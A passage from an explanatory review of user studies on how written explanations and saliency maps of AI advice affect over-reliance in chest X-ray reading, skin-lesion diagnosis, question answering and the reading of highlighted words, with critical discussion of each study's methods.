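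Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. But when the advice was wrong, accuracy with text was 6.2 percentage points lower than with maps and 7.3 points lower than with both. Participants agreed with the advice 67.3% of the time when it came with text, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other explanation types.

Both gaps are between text and another kind of explanation. Kayser and colleagues also compared text with no explanation, and they report a significant effect for one group of cases, in which the advice was wrong but radiologists had rated its rationale as relatively correct. Participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with this advice than with advice that had no explanation. The study is therefore stronger evidence that text increases over-reliance compared with maps than compared with no explanation. Some effects lost statistical significance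 after a correction for the number of comparisons, and the researchers name only one that remained significant, a benefit from combining text and maps.

### People preferred the text

After the 80 cases, participants ranked the four supposed models.

| Condition | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Text and map | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| Advice only | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
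| Map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

Participants ranked text best on average and maps worst, although slightly more of them put the combination first than put text first. Advice without an explanation came last most often. Participants estimated that the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, when the two were equally accurate. After each case, they also rated how useful the explanation had been, and they rated text highest.

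Participants gave higher ratings on cases they got right than on cases they got wrong, by about the same amount for every form. They could to some extent tell a helpful explanation from an unhelpful one, but they rated text more highly than their decisions justified.

Explanations also slowed people down. The average decision took 36.0 seconds with the advice alone, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

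### Good explanations of bad advice

Three radiologists rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for correctness, or how much of their information was clinically true. When the advice was wrong, they rated how well the explanation pointed to signs relevant to the suggested finding, so a high rating meant that it made a plausible case for a wrong diagnosis. The study did not measure faithfulness, which is different from correctness.

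Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating, which gives four combinations:

| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation less correct** | "Revealing": a poor explanation exposes the mistake | "Confusing": a poor explanation casts doubt on good advice |
| **Explanation more correct** | "Misleading": real signs make the mistake plausible | "Convincing": real signs support good advice |

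In one misleading case, the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lung). The radiologists rated the explanations highly, and participants who saw them tended to agree with the diagnosis. In a revealing case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and poor explanations helped participants notice the error.

In the revealing and convincing cases, the explanation and the advice are either both correct or both incorrect. People were most accurate in these cases when they saw both text and a map. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate accuracy with text at 76.5%, and the differences they report imply about 77% with the advice alone, 79% with maps and 84% with both. When the explanation and the advice did not match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with maps and by 3.9 with both, although the second drop was not quite significant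 (p = 0.06).

Text alone showed neither effect clearly, because its correctness made less difference to what people decided. People tended to accept it either way, which helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor, and did harm when the advice was wrong. In the first case, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with maps.

Kayser and colleagues think the combination worked because participants could draw on visual and textual cues together, which seems plausible. For example, if the sentence mentions fluid at the base of the left lung but the map highlights the right shoulder, a doctor has a reason to doubt the advice. But the experiment did not test how people used the two forms. The comparison is also imperfect because the radiologists rated maps, rationales and combinations separately, so the cases that count as matching are partly different X-rays in each condition.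 The statistical model adjusts for the difficulty of each image, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

A doctor also can't know in advance whether an explanation will match the advice. An explanation helps if it gets worse when the prediction is wrong. Making explanations more accurate about the X-ray is not enough, because more accurate explanations of wrong advice mislead people. A faithful saliency map can help if the network relied on something irrelevant, because the doctor will see the colour in the wrong place. A text generator that has learned to find supporting evidence for any given finding is less likely to expose the mistake.

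### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 623 people with no medical background. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

Participants looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, which is an ordinary mole. An image classifier was right about ten of the 12 and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of assistance:

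- the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it;
- the same with a Grad-CAM map;
- the same with three similar photographs that had the predicted label;
- the same with a written explanation from GPT-4V, a vision-language model.

Some participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, while others saw it first. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Assistance | Advice right | Advice wrong | All images |
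|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text helped most when the advice was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The extra harm compared with the bare prediction was barely statistically significant (p = 0.035), and each person saw only two wrong predictions. The four methods rank in the same order in every column, and in each row the loss is 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain. Text apparently made people follow the advice more often, whatever its quality, without making them worse at telling good advice from bad than the other methods did.

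In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes study co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi as stressing that wrong advice hurt more than correct advice helped. Some of this imbalance arises because people started at about 70% accuracy, which left 30 points to gain and 70 to lose.

Text had the best overall result because the advice was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, it added 4.8 points on correct advice and cost 6.5 on wrong advice. The two effects balance when

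$$4.8\,a = 6.5\,(1 - a),$$

which gives $a \approx 0.58$. If people reacted in the same way to a classifier that was right less than 58% of the time, text would leave them worse off than the prediction alone. They might of course become more sceptical of such a classifier, at least if they had some way to discover its mistakes.

Participants were bad at judging the quality of the text explanations. Three dermatologists had rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the advice was right but the explanation was rated poorly, participants were still nearly 12 points more accurate with text than with Grad-CAM, much as in the X-ray study. When the advice was wrong, text weakened the link between participants' confidence and their accuracy.

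Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented a clinical sign in its explanations but often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that one half did not match the other. Participants had just worked through a tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, which include asymmetry and irregular borders, so they may have found an explanation in those terms especially persuasive.

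### Physicians and medical students

The same researchers gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians. The physicians saw 12 photographs that could show any of 34 skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without the AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. AI assistance raised this by about 21 percentage points.

Text helped physicians the least, with a gain of 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the bare prediction. Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. They did on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a report on the published version, gives the same two figures and the same caution. One advantage of text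 was that physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy, at 0.49 compared with 0.08 without the AI.

Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever form of explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience and call medical expertise a "cognitive firewall", but the physicians' accuracy started near 11.5%, so it could not fall by much. A physician who didn't recognise pityriasis rosea, a common rash, and then accepted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be wrong before and after the advice, and the score would not change. The lay participants started with far more correct answers, so their accuracy could fall further.

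To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether or not it was right. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, describes them as "noticeably more deferential to incorrect AI advice". This comparison is fairer than the one with lay people because the students and physicians saw the same kind of case.

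One of the measures behind it has a flaw, however. Xu and colleagues count participants as deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. If the AI got two images wrong, a physician who ignored it and had an 11.5% chance of being right about any image would get both wrong 78% of the time ($0.885^2 \approx 0.78$) and would then count as deferential. The measure therefore mixes deference with lack of knowledge. This also makes it less surprising that the study found deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice.

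Whether people see the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis may also matter. Among physicians who received text, the share of deferential participants was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came first. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in the physicians' firewall. For lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not significant. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders for both groups. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This advice is easy to follow and probably sensible, but the accuracy figures do little to support it.

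Other studies also give mixed results for experts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a mean balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on melanomas and on other lesions) of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations. Scores rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Over-reliance could still have increased, because the overall score combines cases where the AI's advice was correct with cases where it was wrong. For maps alone, Kayser and colleagues cite one study in which visual explanations helped physicians who were not specialists in the task, and another in which maps did not improve the detection of lung nodules.

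### What else differed between text and maps

The two clinical studies found similar gaps between text and maps when the advice was wrong. In the X-ray study, accuracy was 6.2 points lower with text than with maps. In the skin study, the drop in accuracy among lay people was 5.8 points larger with text. Both studies changed more than the form of the explanation, so these results don't establish that sentences are more persuasive than pictures.

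The text and the maps also differed in content. In the X-ray study, a rationale could mention the size and severity of a shadow, express doubt or name an alternative diagnosis, while the map could show only a coarse region. In the skin study, GPT-4V's text listed several features of a mole, while the map marked part of it. People may have followed the text because it gave them more reasons, and they might have followed a chart or an annotated photograph with the same reasons just as readily. The tone of the text may also have influenced them. The radiology model had learned how assertive to sound from real reports, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound confident.

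The explanations also differed in how they were connected to the model that gave the advice. The radiology model wrote its text from the same image features it used for the prediction, although this alone does not make the text faithful. GPT-4V received only the photograph and a separate classifier's diagnosis, which it was instructed to explain.

The maps were not equivalent either. Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing on the kind of network used for the X-rays, but the mole classifier was a vision transformer, where the map depends heavily on how researchers adapt the method. Xu and colleagues specify only that they used the model's last layer. Their lay participants may have seen maps that were a poor guide to the classifier. If so, we can infer little about better maps from the Grad-CAM result.

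A cleaner experiment would keep the content constant and change only the form, as Feldhus and colleagues did when they put saliency scores into template sentences. No participant in these two studies saw the X-ray map written as a sentence, such as "the model relied mainly on the lower left lung", or the rationale drawn as labelled arrows.

The decisions also differed, which may explain why doctors over-relied on text in the X-ray study but apparently not in the skin study. In the X-ray study, they had to accept or reject a suggested finding. In the skin study, they had to make their own diagnosis and could list three, so they could include the AI's suggestion without giving up their first choice.

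### Checking answers to questions about a text

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, studied the problem in question answering. Their 136 participants read short Wikipedia passages, each with a question and an AI's answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Each person saw four correct and four wrong answers. One example question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", but the correct answer was "Khagan".

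Participants saw one of several kinds of explanation or none. The saliency explanations highlighted words in the passage and came from one of two methods, integrated gradients or conservative LRP, or from people who marked the passage by hand. The written explanations came from people or from ChatGPT, and in one condition the explanation only quoted or paraphrased the relevant sentence. Participants believed that an AI had produced everything they saw.

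The explanations always supported the provided answer because ChatGPT was instructed to explain why it was correct. Half of the explanations supported a wrong answer, which makes the experiment a severe test.

No kind of explanation led to significantly better or worse judgements than the others. Some groups had as few as 15 people, so the study could have missed differences as large as those in the clinical studies. It also cannot show whether text caused more over-reliance than highlighted words, because the two families of explanation were tested with different questions.

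People again seem to have preferred explanations that were less useful to them. Those who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with the explanations made worse judgements. Integrated gradients had the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but the people who used them were the most accurate. Two groups without explanations did better than those with ChatGPT's explanations, human highlights or conservative LRP.

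Pafla and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a helpful explanation becomes harmful when it supports a wrong answer. The correlation between trust and scores doesn't establish this on its own. Half of the answers were wrong, so anyone who trusted all of them would score 50%, and participants had to distrust some answers to do better. Noticing mistakes could also have lowered trust, since participants rated their trust at the end, and those who had noticed four mistakes had good reason to give a low rating.

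The condition with quoted sentences suggests that explanations can also help readers check an answer themselves. Participants trusted the quotations more than ChatGPT's explanations, and when the researchers had asked people to explain their own answers, 60 of the 82 explanations were also quotations or paraphrases. A quotation shows readers where to look, so they can check the answer without relying on anyone's argument. In the clinical studies, participants could also see the image, but a lay person who looks again at a mole may still not know how to interpret it.

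Sun defines usefulness as whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision, and treats it as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. One chapter of the thesis is a user study of how people use evidence and free-text rationales when they check a model's verdicts on factual claims. Fact-checking suits this question because researchers can show the evidence with or without an argument about it, while in medicine the two are harder to separate.

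### How people misread highlighted words

An explanation can improve a decision only if people read it correctly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with each word shaded a deeper red the more it had mattered to a model's judgement of the review. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model.

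The colours were random. This was deliberate, because it separated the effect of the colour from that of the word. If people read the map as intended, only the colour should affect their ratings. It did have by far the strongest effect, but several other things mattered too:

- Ratings rose with the length of a word up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured background.
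- Words in long sentences got lower ratings.
- Words with a strong positive or negative meaning got higher ratings.
- The same colour got a lower rating if other words in the sentence were darker.
- Ratings crept upwards over the course of the experiment.

The effect of emotional words suggests that people's ratings partly reflected which words they would have used themselves, instead of what they were asked. Their comments support this. One worker gave a full stop a rating of 3, although it was coloured red, because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. If a model did rely on punctuation, a faithful map would show it, but a reader like this one would discount that evidence of a problem.

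Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again with integrated gradients in place of random colours. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. Most other effects appeared in only one or two studies, so they may depend on the language, the task or the saliency scores.

The researchers also tried two remedies. Bar charts above the words removed the effect of word length, because every word had a bar of the same width. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the expected errors removed the upward drift in the ratings but introduced a new distortion related to word length. Neither remedy corrected most of the other effects.

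These experiments measured how people read a map, not whether they made worse decisions with it. They still complicate the comparison between maps and text in the clinical studies. If people followed maps less than sentences, this may be partly because they misunderstood the colours. A lower rate of agreement with wrong advice would then reflect confusion rather than better judgement. Confusion is probably not the whole explanation, though, because in the X-ray results the correctness of a map affected participants' decisions more than the correctness of a rationale did.
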